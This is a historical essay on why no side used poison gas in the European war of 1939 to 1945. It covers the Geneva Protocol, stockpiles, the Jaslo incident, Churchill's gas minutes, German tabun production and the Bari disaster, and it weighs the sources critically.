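# Why poison gas was not used in the European war, 1939 to 1945

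## The treaty, the stockpiles and the first tests, 1925 to 1941

Poison gas was a routine weapon of the First World War. The German army released about 170 tons of chlorine near Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April 1915. Britain and France replied with gas, and by 1917 the armies on the Western Front had moved from chlorine to phosgene and then to mustard gas. When war began again in September 1939, few people ruled out its use. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia three years earlier, and Japan was using it in China. Many European civilians had done anti-gas training. Britain, Germany and the United States together went on to make considerably more gas than all the armies had fired from 1914 to 1918, but none of them began a gas war in Europe.

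Gas was not used in the first two years of the war partly because of the 1925 treaty, but more because stockpiles were small. It also mattered that, on a few occasions, officers and ministers who had a reason or an excuse to use gas decided not to.

### The gases

Mustard gas filled most of the wartime stockpiles. It is an oily liquid that gives off a vapour, and both blister the skin, eyes and lungs, often hours after contact, so a soldier can walk through it without knowing that he is hurt. It disables far more people than it kills, and it stays on the ground long after an attack. Phosgene injures the lungs, can kill within a day or two, and disperses quickly. Nerve agents block the enzyme that lets muscles relax, so the victim stops breathing. The first two were tabun and sarin, and Germany made tabun in secret during the war.

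How armies could use a gas depended on how long it lingered. *The Rise of CB Weapons*, a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 1971), describes the doctrine that most armies carried over from the First World War. A commander could fire phosgene at a position he meant to assault, because the air would clear before his own men arrived. Mustard gas lingered, so it suited ground he did not intend to cross. He could use it to seal off enemy reserves, guard the flank of an advance, or contaminate a position he was leaving. A modest change in the weather could multiply the weight of munitions needed for the same effect by ten or twenty, and many staff officers disliked planning around gas for that reason.

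### What the Geneva Protocol banned

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but left states free to develop, make and store them. Some of the major European powers reserved the right to retaliate in kind when they ratified it. These reservations reduced the ban to a promise not to use such weapons first, and a government could describe its own stockpile as a means of enforcing the treaty. As SIPRI observed, a government that later changed its mind could also build on the same stockpile.

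Britain and Germany were parties to the Geneva Protocol. The United States had signed but not ratified it, so it did not legally bind Washington during the war. Every peacetime president from Warren Harding to Franklin Roosevelt nonetheless pledged to keep to it, according to the historian Barton Bernstein's 1985 American Heritage article *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II*. Italy's record gave reason to doubt that ratification meant much. It had ratified without reservation in 1928 and then used gas on a substantial scale against Ethiopia, which had just joined the treaty.

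When war broke out, Britain and Germany exchanged pledges reaffirming that they would not use gas first (Legro 1994, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*). Neither government relied on the other's word, and Britain's War Cabinet ordered more mustard gas and phosgene within weeks.

### How much gas there was

Bernstein put American production of chemical agents at about 135,000 tons, German production at about 70,000 and British production at about 40,000. SIPRI gives lower figures for Britain and Germany, but the ranking is the same. It estimated British production at roughly 35,000 tons by working back from the weight of munitions that the British dumped at sea after the war, and it cites an American survey that put German production at 62,000.

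These totals cover the whole war, so they show little about what any of the three could have done in 1939 or 1940. The United States held 642 short tons of mustard in June 1940. Britain had 1,485 tons in bulk storage that December, plus perhaps 500 tons of other agents. Germany began the war with more than either, but still not much for a gas war. One German estimate was that 25,000 tons of mustard would cover about five months of retaliation, and planners generally assumed that starting a gas war would take much more than retaliating. Agents also had to be loaded into shells, bombs or spray gear before they could be used, and Germany kept a substantial share of its output in bulk. In Poland and France, its army also lacked enough protective equipment to fight a gas war that it had started.

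SIPRI judges that at the end of 1939 every major belligerent suspected its enemies of being ready to begin gas warfare, but that none of them was. Stockpiles did not grow large enough to make first use a real option, outside a last-ditch emergency, until 1941 or 1942. The early restraint therefore deserves less credit than the later totals suggest, because governments were declining to use a weapon they barely had.

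### Jaslo, September 1939

The first test came within days of the German invasion of Poland. German engineers reached a bridge over the Wisloka river near Jaslo, in Galicia, that the retreating Poles had blocked with barbed wire and movable barriers. As the engineers pulled these away, explosive charges went off among cans and drums and sprayed the area with a peculiar-smelling liquid. The men were in the middle of a fight and ignored it. They slept that night in a crowded tent in the same dirty clothes, and by morning some had blisters and swellings around the eyes, under the arms and at the groin. One or two died a few days later. Authorities in Berlin put the number of casualties at fourteen.

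These details come from Lieutenant-General Herman Ochsner, who commanded the German chemical troops and flew to Jaslo with two others to investigate. They arrived three or four days after the fight. The smell still hung about the bridge, and chemical analysis confirmed mustard gas. Ochsner wrote his account for the United States Army in 1948 and 1949. SIPRI, which reprints it, warns that it is one man's view, but Ochsner saw the physical evidence himself and was trained to assess it.

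German headquarters then waited to see whether anything similar happened elsewhere, but no further attack came. Troops found similar cans in other places, and the Germans later learned that the Polish army used the contents, which held a high proportion of real mustard, for training in gas defence. Ochsner and his colleagues concluded that the Polish supreme command had not ordered the attack. Gas at a single bridge would have gained Poland nothing, would have shown the Germans which agent the Poles had, and would have branded Poland as the first to break the ban. Ochsner wrote that the conclusion was "a great relief to us."

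The inference was reasonable, and Legro accepts that it was correct, but he thinks it owed more to hope than to analysis, which seems fair. The German command wanted the incident to be small and read the evidence that way. Cans of mustard gas in several places could as easily have suggested a wider plan, and a command looking for a pretext could have cited the dead soldiers, the laboratory result and the fact that the enemy had struck first.

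Accounts differ on whether Germany used the Jaslo incident for propaganda. Legro, citing a German file of 23 September 1939, says that the Foreign Ministry wanted to do so but that General Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, stopped it, apparently for fear of setting off a gas war. SIPRI describes a sizeable propaganda campaign alleging that Britain had supplied the mines, with radio broadcasts and with leaflets mailed around the world from Denmark. Halder may have persuaded the army but not other parts of the government, or he may only have delayed the campaign. Both accounts agree that Germany did not respond with gas.

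Germany was also accused of using gas in Poland. A newspaper correspondent in Warsaw reported mustard gas bombs on the city's suburbs on 3 September 1939, and the Polish government in exile repeated the charge. In May 1942 German military authorities reportedly admitted that their forces had used gas once in the Polish campaign, by mistake. SIPRI's account gives no further details of that admission, and a single newspaper report is weak evidence.

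Germany also had a practical reason not to retaliate for Jaslo. It was winning in Poland, and then in France, by moving fast, and gas would have slowed it down. Mustard on the ground would have obstructed Germany's own advance the next day as well as the enemy. Gas munitions would have taken up room in supply columns, and neighbouring units would have had to coordinate their movements around each attack, although the army preferred to leave such decisions to commanders on the spot. Above all, an enemy who replied with mustard could have stopped the advance. In June 1940 the losing side began to consider using gas.

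### The British invasion plan, June 1940

British officers at a staff meeting in April 1940 noted that government policy was to use gas only in retaliation, but added that the policy might change "when the gloves are really off". By June, the army had left most of its equipment in France, and a German landing in Britain looked likely.

On 15 June General Sir John Dill, Chief of the Imperial General Staff and professional head of the army, circulated a memorandum titled "The Use of Gas in Home Defence". *Memo from Winston Churchill to General Ismay*, an article in the Scottish newspaper The Herald, quotes it from the archives. Dill wanted Britain to spray gas on a German landing even if the Germans had not used gas themselves. He argued mainly on tactical grounds that troops crowded and confused on a beach would make a splendid target, that spray from aircraft would probably affect more of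 them than high explosive, and that aircraft could deliver it quickly, which mattered because Britain might get very little warning. He also argued that, with national existence at stake against an enemy who recognised no rules except expediency, Britain should use whatever offered the best chance of success.

His own staff objected. The Director of Home Defence replied that Britain would be throwing away the moral advantage of keeping its pledges in return for "a minor tactical surprise", and that German retaliation would be very serious on a small and overcrowded island. Major General Henderson wrote that some officers would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won." A larger stockpile or better civil defence might have answered the Director's point about retaliation, but could not have answered Henderson's objection.

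Churchill sided with Dill. On 30 June he sent a minute to General Hastings Ismay, his military assistant and link to the Chiefs of Staff. He asked for the monthly output of gas, told Ismay to speed it up, and named beaches and bridgeheads as the best places to use mustard. He saw "no need to wait for the enemy to adopt such methods", since the Germans would adopt them if they thought it would benefit them. He asked Ismay to consult the home defence command on whether drenching a landing with gas would help, so the minute was not quite an order to use it. Six days earlier, according to Aspects of History's *Churchill and Mustard Gas*, a directive to the RAF commander in Northern Ireland had already been drafted. It covered the use of gas against invading Germans and any members of the Irish Republican Army who supported them.

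The RAF had prepared to spray gas by October 1940, when an appendix to an Air Staff paper, *Distribution of Gas Weapons in the United Kingdom*, listed the spray containers at each airfield. Five stations for Lysanders, the army's light cooperation aircraft, held 50 containers each, enough for two squadron sorties apiece. Four medium-bomber stations held 100 each and a fifth held 50. One squadron of Wellington heavy bombers had trained with the largest containers and had enough at its base for a single sortie. The airfield stocks were enough for 29 squadron sorties, or about 350 individual flights, and depots held a further reserve. Gas sprayed on a few crowded beaches could have done terrible harm, but these stocks would not have sustained a gas war for long, and the stores held no more Lysander or medium-bomber containers until new production began.

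The rest of the British effort was in worse shape. In late September Churchill discovered that the mustard gas factory at Randle, in Cheshire, was still not working at full capacity almost a year after the War Cabinet had ordered it to, and that the services had hardly any shells or containers for gas. The following January the Chiefs of Staff reported that defences against gas were in fairly good order but preparations for retaliation were not (Pound, Dill and Portal (1941)). Their next report, the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Chemical Warfare* (1941), stated in February that the navy had no gas shells. The army had filled about 50,000 for its standard field gun but had fuzes for only 23,000, and had released 20,000 of the shells to the Middle East.

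The Germans did not know this. Ochsner wrote afterwards that they had expected the British to use every weapon that offered even slight hope against an invasion, including non-persistent gas on the approaching boats and barriers of mustard gas behind the beaches.

### "We should never begin"

On 28 September 1940, three months after he had backed Dill, Churchill sent Ismay another minute on gas. The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes its key sentence: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". This looks like a reversal of the June minute.

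The change may be smaller than it looks, because the two minutes deal with different situations. In June Churchill was writing about German soldiers on British soil, and in September about how Britain might retaliate against "the German civil population". He could have held both views at once and thought of the beaches as a special case. But the September sentence makes no exception for the beaches, and the planners who received it did not assume one. The Air Staff paper of 8 October covers a German invasion in some detail. It lists much the same targets as Dill (troops on the beaches and coming ashore, landing grounds, and the ports and airfields behind the invasion) and treats gas against all of them as a reply to German gas.

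That condition would delay spray attacks, because spray equipment took about twelve hours to fit, whereas crews could load gas bombs onto existing racks almost at once. A squadron that waited for the Germans to use gas first would lose half a day, possibly when the beaches were fullest, even though speed had been one of Dill's main arguments for spray.

Dill's plan probably never became policy but was never entirely abandoned. By October the written plans were for retaliation only. But the containers were on the airfields, and the Prime Minister, who would have had to decide, had already said he saw no need to wait for the enemy to use gas first. SIPRI concludes that there is some evidence Britain would have used gas if a German force had gained a foothold. The Germans never landed, so nobody had to choose between the June minute and the September one.

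Weakness did make the War Office cautious elsewhere. Late in 1940, after reports that the Italians in Ethiopia were preparing to use gas, the British commander in the Middle East suggested threatening retaliation in kind. The War Office refused because it doubted that Britain could or would carry out the threat. It also feared that if Britain drew attention to Italian gas and then did nothing, Germany would conclude that Britain was afraid of a gas war. According to Legro, the instruction was not to publicize any Italian use of gas.

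### Reports from the Soviet front, summer 1941

In July 1941, the month after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, the Soviet government announced that its troops had captured a German manual on the offensive use of gas, and said that Germany was preparing to attack with it. The official German news agency promptly replied that the manual was a training guide of a kind allowed by the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol did allow such guides. The German side added that Germany would respond if the Soviets used the discovery as an excuse to begin gas warfare.

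During the same summer the German high command received five reports that Soviet forces had already used gas, one involving a bomber, two involving artillery and two involving armoured vehicles. Investigators decided that there was not enough objective evidence that the attacks had taken place. But because twelve German soldiers had mustard injuries, they allowed that a Soviet aircraft might have dropped a single gas bomb. The high command took the matter no further.

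This was harder to dismiss than Jaslo, which the Germans could plausibly explain as a local blunder at one bridge. They now had several reports from a front where both sides were already fighting with little regard for the laws of war, and twelve men had burns that high explosive does not cause. False reports of gas are common in battle, and some or all of the other four may have been mistaken. Even so, the German command asked for a standard of proof that few battlefield reports could meet, when a lower one would have justified a gas attack. Legro sees this as a sign of military culture, by which he means an armed service's settled beliefs about how best to fight wars. In his view, officers who do not want a weapon look for reasons to discount the enemy's use of it.

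Fear would also have kept Germany from using gas against the Soviet Union. The German army was again advancing quickly, and mustard gas would have helped the defenders more than the attackers. German intelligence also believed the Soviet Union had an enormous gas industry. One wartime German estimate put Soviet output at 8,000 tons a month or more, enough to match Germany's entire wartime production in under nine months. Ochsner and his colleagues had read captured Soviet manuals and thought the Red Army understood very well how gas could help troops in prepared positions. They continued to expect a Soviet gas attack through the autumn of 1941, and did so again the following summer.

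## Public threats, a hidden German advantage and the Bari disaster, 1942 to early 1944

German officers expected a Soviet gas attack, and the Soviet government feared a German one. Early in 1942 Stalin asked Churchill for help. The War Office had refused to threaten Italy over gas in 1940, but Churchill now agreed to threaten Germany publicly on the Soviet Union's behalf.

### Churchill's broadcast, 10 May 1942

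Churchill made the threat on the radio, in a passage reprinted by the environmental health scientist von Hippel (2022) in the Churchill journal Finest Hour. He said that Britain would not use gas unless the Germans used it first, but that it would treat an unprovoked gas attack on the Soviet Union exactly like an attack on itself. The RAF would then carry gas warfare "far and wide against military objectives in Germany". Bernstein's American Heritage article calls this a threat to German cities. Churchill did not use the word "cities", but many of the objectives were in them, and bombers flying at night could not have kept gas away from people living nearby.

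According to Legro, the Chiefs of Staff feared that the promise might lead to gas warfare at once, and many officers were upset that Britain could not check a Soviet claim. A mistaken or invented report from the Soviet front could have led Britain to bomb Germany with gas. The Germans would have regarded that as first use and could have retaliated against London. Churchill left himself a way out by saying that Britain would act if it was "satisfied" that Hitler had committed the outrage. This left the decision to the British government, which would still have had to rely largely on Soviet evidence.

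The German government replied that Churchill, "mad with desperation", was planning to use gas first and had invented a German plot as cover. It warned of a "fearful revenge" on the British people and boasted that German industry was far better equipped for gas warfare than Britain's. The boast was true of Britain alone, but not of Britain and the United States combined.

### The Kerch quarries

As Churchill spoke, the German army was attacking the Kerch peninsula, at the eastern end of Crimea. When the Soviet front there collapsed, about 13,000 soldiers and civilians took refuge in the limestone quarries at Adzhimushkay, outside the city. The Germans fenced off the quarries, blocked the entrances, and bombed and shelled them. The last defenders held out until 30 October. Estimates of the number who survived range from 48 to about 300. Some survivors testified that the Germans had also used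 gas against them.

In the German version, Ochsner reportedly asked to drive the defenders out with an irritant gas that was not meant to kill, and was refused by his superiors. The evidence usually given is Halder's diary for 13 June 1942. The history blog World War Two Daily quotes part of that entry, in which Halder notes a meeting with Ochsner, the enemy's growing interest in chemical warfare, and the conditions for gas warfare on the Volkhov river. The Volkhov is near Leningrad, and the quoted lines do not mention the quarries. Even if Ochsner's superiors firmly refused in June, a unit at Kerch could have used irritant smoke on its own initiative.

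Other evidence that seems to support the allegation is weaker than it looks:

- Newspapers carried rumours of a new German weapon at Kerch in mid-May, before the siege of the quarries had properly begun. United Press Association's *Kerch City Still in Russian Hands* (1942) passed on a Swedish volunteer's story of shells that burst men's lungs, but added that some usually reliable neutral reports denied there was any new weapon, unless massed flamethrowers counted as one.
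- In 1966 the Zentrale Stelle der Landesjustizverwaltungen, West Germany's central office for investigating Nazi crimes, opened a preliminary file on an allegation that the German high command had killed more than 63,000 people with poison gas at Kerch in May 1942. That is nearly five times the number in the quarries. A preliminary file shows that someone made the accusation, not that it was true.
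- German and Soviet witnesses described gas vans near Adzhimushkay in 1942. According to Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial and archive, the killers suffocated some prisoners on the drive from the city prison and threw the bodies into a trench near the village. This was murder of captives, and it does not show what happened in the tunnels.

The survivors' testimony should be taken seriously, and German troops may well have used irritant gas or toxic smoke. But smoke and fumes from explosives can also suffocate people underground, and the evidence does not establish that the Germans used a lethal war gas or that the high command ordered it. Britain did not invoke Churchill's promise over Kerch. If it had tried, it would have faced the problem the Chiefs of Staff had foreseen, with much less information than historians have now.

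### Roosevelt's warning and pledge

The American government had also argued over whether to speak publicly about gas. Soon after Pearl Harbor, Secretary of State Cordell Hull proposed announcing that the United States would observe the ban on gas. Secretary of War Henry Stimson objected that an announcement would start a moral debate at home, delay production and make the country look weak. He thought only fear of retaliation would deter the enemy, and that the best course for the moment was "to keep our mouths tight shut".

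Churchill's broadcast undercut that policy, and within a month the President issued his own threat. Roosevelt (1942) addressed only Japan in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*. He cited authoritative reports that Japanese forces were using gas in China. He warned that if Japan continued to use gas against China or any other Allied country, the United States would treat it as an attack on itself and answer with "retaliation in kind and in full measure".

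Churchill had threatened to retaliate if gas was used, but Roosevelt was threatening to retaliate for gas attacks that he said were already happening, so his warning was tested at once. Reports of Japanese gas attacks in China kept coming, and he did not retaliate. He and his advisers attributed the incidents to local commanders rather than a new policy in Tokyo, and Bernstein thinks they were right. In July 1942 the British army decided to ignore reports that left little doubt about Japanese use of gas in China, in case British retaliation led to unrestricted Japanese use of gas in India. Both governments were now making threats in public, but they handled evidence of actual gas attacks as cautiously as before.

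In April 1943 the British embassy told Washington that Churchill had made another statement about German gas. The State Department adviser Dunn (1943), in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, recorded that Roosevelt saw no useful purpose in making a similar statement then. Less than six weeks later, on 8 June, Roosevelt made one, saying that reports of serious Axis preparations were arriving more and more often.

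In his June 1943 statement, Roosevelt promised that the United States would "under no circumstances" use gas unless its enemies used it first. Because the Geneva Protocol did not bind the United States, this was the clearest commitment against first use that the country had made during the war. He also extended the 1942 warning to all the Axis powers. The New Zealand newspaper report *Gas Warfare* (Wairarapa Times-Age, 1943) quotes his threat of full and swift retaliation against "munition centres, seaports, and other military objectives" throughout the territory of any Axis country that used gas. If Britain and the United States kept their word, both would then have had to respond to a German gas attack on Soviet troops.

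Berlin radio answered on 9 June. The Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943) reported that the broadcast denied the Axis was thinking of using gas and said the "Anglo-Saxons" always tried to create an alibi for using banned weapons. Berlin radio had made much the same charge against Churchill the year before. In both replies the German government presented gas as something only its enemies would want to use, which fell well short of threatening to use it first.

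### Tabun and sarin

Germany's boast about its chemical industry was better founded than the Allies knew. On 23 December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company I.G. Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he was exposed to a spilled drop of tabun, a compound he had just made. His pupils narrowed, his head ached and he had trouble breathing. According to the medical review *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a 1935 Reich ordinance required Farben to report such a discovery to the War Office. In December 1938 Schrader made sarin, which he found to be about ten times as toxic as tabun.

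Turning tabun from a laboratory compound into a weapon took several years. The high command ordered a factory in 1939, and the factory began production in 1942 at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau. Concentration camp prisoners had to make tabun and fill munitions with it without adequate protection, and some accidents were fatal.

Popular accounts often exaggerate the size of the German nerve agent programme, especially its sarin production. Von Hippel dates sarin production to September 1939 and says that Germany raised its output of war gases to 12,000 tons a month. Six months at that rate would have exceeded Germany's output for the entire war. The technical review *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents* puts German wartime output at a minimum of 12,000 tons of tabun, 60 tons of sarin and 3 tons of soman, a third nerve agent that German chemists first made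 in 1944. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* also gives more than 12,000 tons of tabun, but says only that the amount of sarin was smaller. On these figures, tabun made up a large part of the German stockpile by the end of the war and sarin very little of it.

### Ambros and Hitler, 15 May 1943

Otto Ambros, the Farben chemist in charge of building the tabun factory, briefed Hitler on gas at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia on 15 May 1943. Ambros gave the fullest account of the meeting as a defendant before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal.

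Gas was the last item on the agenda and took about an hour. Armaments minister Albert Speer and another official reported on the general situation. Ambros then presented a table of the General Staff's requirements, factory output and stocks. Germany had met less than half the requirement for most gases, and Hitler was disappointed. He asked what the other side was doing. Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, could perhaps make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler accepted this but said Germany had a monopoly on tabun.

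Ambros said he had "justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known abroad". He told Hitler that tabun had appeared in print as early as 1902 and that sarin was in the patent literature. He said that if Germany used these gases, other countries could very soon copy them and produce them in much larger quantities.

Later writers have made the exchange more dramatic. In von Hippel's version, the men met to debate using gas against the advancing Soviet army, and Ambros persuaded Hitler that the Allies already had greater capacity to make nerve agents. According to his own testimony, Ambros was reviewing supplies, and he predicted what other countries could do after a German attack. He also testified that Hitler did not seem to want to use gas, although people around him did. He named Joseph Goebbels, Martin Bormann and Robert Ley as the advocates, but said he had never spoken to any of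 them.

In HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* (2011), which draws partly on Speer's memoirs, Hitler leaves the meeting abruptly, and this settles the matter for the rest of the war. Ambros's account does not fit this well. He said that those at the meeting also discussed an army proposal to expand tabun production, which the army withdrew a few months later. Hitler's advisers would have had little reason to discuss making more tabun if he had just given up on it, and in August 1944 they again urged him to use gas. The HistoryNet version is also not a fully independent record, because the key lines of dialogue match Ambros's testimony almost word for word.

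The same article reports the chemist Frank Dinan's argument that Ambros lied to Hitler. Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. He adds that Farben's patent was secret and that Ambros, as a board member, must have known this. He suspects that Speer, who opposed using gas, brought Ambros along so that the two could talk Hitler out of it.

This is possible, but Ambros may have been careless rather than dishonest. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use as Chemical Warfare Agents* (Boczkowski, Popiel and colleagues, 2025) describes a close relative of tabun that a doctoral student named Schall made in 1898. His supervisor, Michaelis, published its correct structure in 1903. Nobody noticed that the compound was poisonous, so an Allied chemist would not have learned from the article that it could be a weapon. But the article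 could be an innocent origin for Ambros's claim about 1902. Dinan's point about the secret patent is harder to answer.

Germany's tabun production and its failure to use tabun are well documented, but the evidence for the conversation is the word of Ambros and Speer, who both had reputations to repair. Ambros was on trial before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, which convicted him over Farben's use of slave labour. Its judgment said only that he "may be credited" with having helped dissuade Hitler from using gas. Speer had also been convicted at Nuremberg, and he published his memoirs after serving his sentence. It is easy to believe that Ambros gave Hitler discouraging figures, since other people at the meeting could have contradicted them. It is much less certain that his remark about tabun changed Hitler's mind, because by Ambros's own account Hitler was not set on using gas.

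### Two mistakes about nerve agents

Ambros was wrong about what the Allies had, whether or not he knew it. They had no stock of tabun or sarin, and they did not know that Germany was mass-producing a nerve agent. Their chemists were doing related research, however. Boczkowski and colleagues relate that a British team under Bernard Saunders made DFP, a weaker relative of the nerve agents, in 1941, and that American researchers tested about 200 substances as possible war gases. The Soviet chemist Kabachnik made sarin independently in 1944.

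Von Hippel suggests that German chemists noticed American journals had stopped publishing on compounds related to nerve agents and took this as a sign of secret nerve agent research. American censors were actually holding back work on DDT, an insecticide the Germans already knew about. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about what Ambros was thinking.

The German mistake made retaliation look even worse than it would have been. The effect of the Allied mistake is less obvious, but Churchill and Roosevelt might have worded their threats more carefully had they known that Germany might answer with something deadlier than mustard or phosgene. Because Germany kept tabun secret, it might still have surprised the Allies with it but could not use it to frighten them.

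The Allies could not have retaliated with nerve agents, but they could have used a great deal of mustard gas and phosgene, and by 1943 they had the bombers to deliver it. HistoryNet's article therefore overstates the case in saying that they could not have retaliated in kind. Ambros's warning about ethylene gave Hitler a reason for caution that did not depend on any mistake about tabun.

### Bari, 2 December 1943

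The Allies had to keep gas close to the front to make their threats credible. Intelligence officers feared that Germany would use gas against the landings on the Italian mainland, and the army shipped in stocks for retaliation. Kleber and Birdsell (1966), in *The Chemical Warfare Service*, the US Army's official history, conclude that the army shipped them "too soon". One of the ships, the American freighter SS John Harvey, was in the harbour at Bari, on the Adriatic coast, with 2,000 mustard bombs of 100 pounds each.

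German aircraft raided Bari on 2 December 1943 to disrupt supplies for the Allied advance. Burning debris set fire to the John Harvey, which exploded. Some of its mustard gas mixed with the oil floating on the harbour, and some drifted over the town in a cloud of smoke. The raid sank sixteen Allied ships and partly destroyed four more, leaving many sailors in the water.

The medical staff treating them did not know about the cargo. The burns had not yet appeared, and the rescued men looked like ordinary victims of shock and cold. Staff wrapped them in blankets and gave them warm tea while the oil was still on their skin. A later report compared this to being "dipped into a solution of mustard-in-oil" and then left for a long time to absorb it. Prompt washing and a change of clothes would have spared some of the men the worst injuries.

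At least 617 military personnel and merchant seamen suffered mustard injuries, and 83 of them died. Von Hippel takes these figures from a 1947 medical report by S. F. Alexander. Nobody has a reliable count of civilian casualties. Legro writes that about 1,000 civilians died at Bari, as well as soldiers, and that many of the deaths came from contaminated water and air. Bombs and fires also killed people that night, so his figure cannot be taken as the number killed by gas.

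Churchill was stunned that the Americans had sent such a ship into so exposed a port, and he expected German propaganda to exploit the disaster. General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in the Mediterranean, ordered censorship, which Roosevelt and the British War Cabinet approved. Doctors could describe the injuries only in general terms. When it became clear that the secret would get out, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the senior British and American commanders, prepared a statement. In it, they repeated that the Allies would not use gas unless the enemy used it first, said they were fully prepared to retaliate, and acknowledged the accident as "a calculated risk".

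Legro counts the cover-up as evidence that the British military was keen to avoid a gas war. It certainly was not looking for a pretext, but Bari was a weaker test of restraint than Jaslo or the 1941 reports from the Soviet front, because Allied commanders knew that the gas was their own and had nothing to retaliate for. The greater danger was that troops or commanders who did not know about the cargo would blame the Germans, or that Germany would treat the bombs as proof of an Allied plan to attack with gas. Secrecy reduced the second risk but increased the first.

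Germany does not seem to have been planning the gas attack that the bombs were meant to deter. Kleber and Birdsell report that the Allies found small German gas stores in Sicily, placed and stored in a way that suggested the Germans did not intend to use them. On the mainland, the Allies found no clear sign that the Germans intended to use gas, even along the mountain defences, where the Germans had a good tactical opportunity.

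### Anzio, 1944

Legro describes a second accident in Italy, during the battle at Anzio, south of Rome. A German shell hit an Allied depot containing chemical munitions, and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that the release was an accident, and the German commander believed him. If this happened, it was more dangerous than Bari, because the German commander had to take an enemy's word while gas was moving towards his own men.

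However, without a unit record or a German report to back it up, the Anzio release is best treated as an anecdote. Legro's only source is Lord Ritchie-Calder, who worked on political warfare at the Foreign Office during the war and told the story in a book published in 1968. Legro also dates the landing to 1943, although it took place in January 1944, and names neither commander.

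## Normandy, Churchill's proposal and the German collapse, 1944 to 1945

### The beaches

In June 1940 Sir John Dill proposed spraying gas on German soldiers crowded together on British beaches if they invaded. In June 1944 the Allies had to land on a short stretch of French coast, where the Germans could have used mustard gas in much the same way. It would have burned the first troops ashore and left the ground dangerous for everyone who followed.

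After the war an American army expert on chemical warfare, quoted in Bernstein's American Heritage article, concluded that German gas could have delayed the invasion by six months. He thought this might have given Germany time to finish its V-weapons, the flying bombs and long-range rockets it was building to attack Britain. This is one specialist's guess, but American planners had also worried before the invasion that Germany would use gas against it. In December 1943, after the United States suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days at Tarawa, the head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service asked to use gas against Japan. Major General Thomas Handy of the Operations Division objected that this might give the Germans "an excuse for using gas as a defensive weapon" against the landings in France.

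British intelligence officers expected Germany not to use gas. They explained why in an undated paper of the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee, written after the "Anglo-American invasion of the Continent", which could mean Italy rather than Normandy. Two of their reasons had grown stronger since their previous assessment: the Allies controlled the air, and Germany's smaller allies, who were poorly equipped for gas warfare, might desert sooner if Germany began it. The officers also thought German leaders now had to consider what would happen if they lost, since using gas would damage any chance of negotiating and make Allied punishment harsher. They thought Hitler might still order the use of gas if he faced imminent military disaster, particularly if he believed the Allies had relaxed their preparations or if he had a new gas, which they did not know he already had.

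Before the Normandy landings, Churchill suggested cutting the workforce that made gas and gas weapons. The Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare advised him to wait until after the assault, and he agreed to reconsider the idea thirty days after D-Day.

The British Chiefs of Staff also feared that their own side might provoke a gas attack. Eisenhower, now Supreme Allied Commander, intended to use white phosphorus, which burns fiercely and gives off thick smoke. The Ministry of Defence warned that it was legal to use it for smoke screens or to start fires, but that using it mainly against people might breach the Geneva Protocol. The Germans might have responded to a breach with gas. Eisenhower refused to back down. By the time the dispute reached Churchill on 21 June, the first assault was over and the Germans had not used gas on the beaches, and he apparently let the matter drop.

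### Churchill's minute of 6 July 1944

About a week after D-Day, Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at Britain. Bernstein puts the toll at 2,700 dead, 10,000 injured and more than 200,000 damaged homes. On 6 July the Ministry of Information's survey of public opinion, the *Home Intelligence Weekly Report* (1944), described the flying bomb as "the only black spot in the picture". Good news from the fronts had encouraged people to expect victory that year, and spirits had really suffered only in London. According to Schmidt's *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), Churchill told the House of Commons, also on 6 July, that the flying bomb raised "grave questions" about the future conduct of the war.

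On 6 July 1944, thirty days after D-Day, Churchill was due to reconsider the gas workforce. Instead, he sent Ismay a four-page minute asking the military to study being the first to use gas. The Herald prints most of the minute.

Churchill began by saying he would not use gas unless it was "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year. He then dismissed the moral objection. Everybody had used gas in the last war, he wrote, without complaint from "the moralists or the Church". He added that people had regarded the bombing of open cities as forbidden in that war, but now everybody did it, and he compared the change to fashion in women's skirts. He also argued that gas was no crueller than high explosive, since nearly everyone who was gassed recovered.

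Churchill wanted "a cold-blooded calculation" of how Britain would benefit from using gas, by which he mainly meant mustard. He considered using it in Normandy, where the Allies needed more ground and risked being "cooped up in a small area". He guessed that they could deliver twenty tons of gas for every German ton, and that German bombers carrying gas would suffer heavy losses. He also considered using it against Germany itself. If the bombardment of London became "a serious nuisance" and large rockets hit many centres of government and labour, he might ask the Chiefs of Staff to support him in drenching the cities of the Ruhr and elsewhere, so that most of their people would need constant medical attention. He thought gas could also stop work at German flying-bomb launch sites.

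These passages are hard to reconcile. A serious nuisance is much less than a matter of life or death, and Churchill did not explain how gassing the Ruhr would shorten the war by a year. He wrote that he might not ask for gas for weeks or months, but that if Britain used it, "let us do it one hundred per cent". He was asking for a study, but he already leaned towards using gas.

Churchill also drew a doubtful conclusion from German behaviour. He reasoned that the Germans had refrained from gassing the beaches only because they feared retaliation, and that "what is to their detriment is to our advantage". He may well have been right about their motive, but a gas war could have hurt both sides, so Germany's fear of one did not prove that Britain would gain from it.

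Churchill told the staff to leave his allies out of the calculation, because he would "square" Stalin and Roosevelt himself. Persuading Roosevelt would have been difficult after the president's pledge of June 1943, and much of the bomber force Britain would have needed was American. Churchill would also have had to break his own public promise of May 1942.

### The planners' answer

The Joint Planning Staff, which prepared studies for the Chiefs of Staff, had already assessed gas negatively as a way of retaliating. Schmidt says this assessment had left Churchill dissatisfied. Churchill now asked for sensible people to do the work, not "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists". On 25 July he lost patience and demanded the report within three days.

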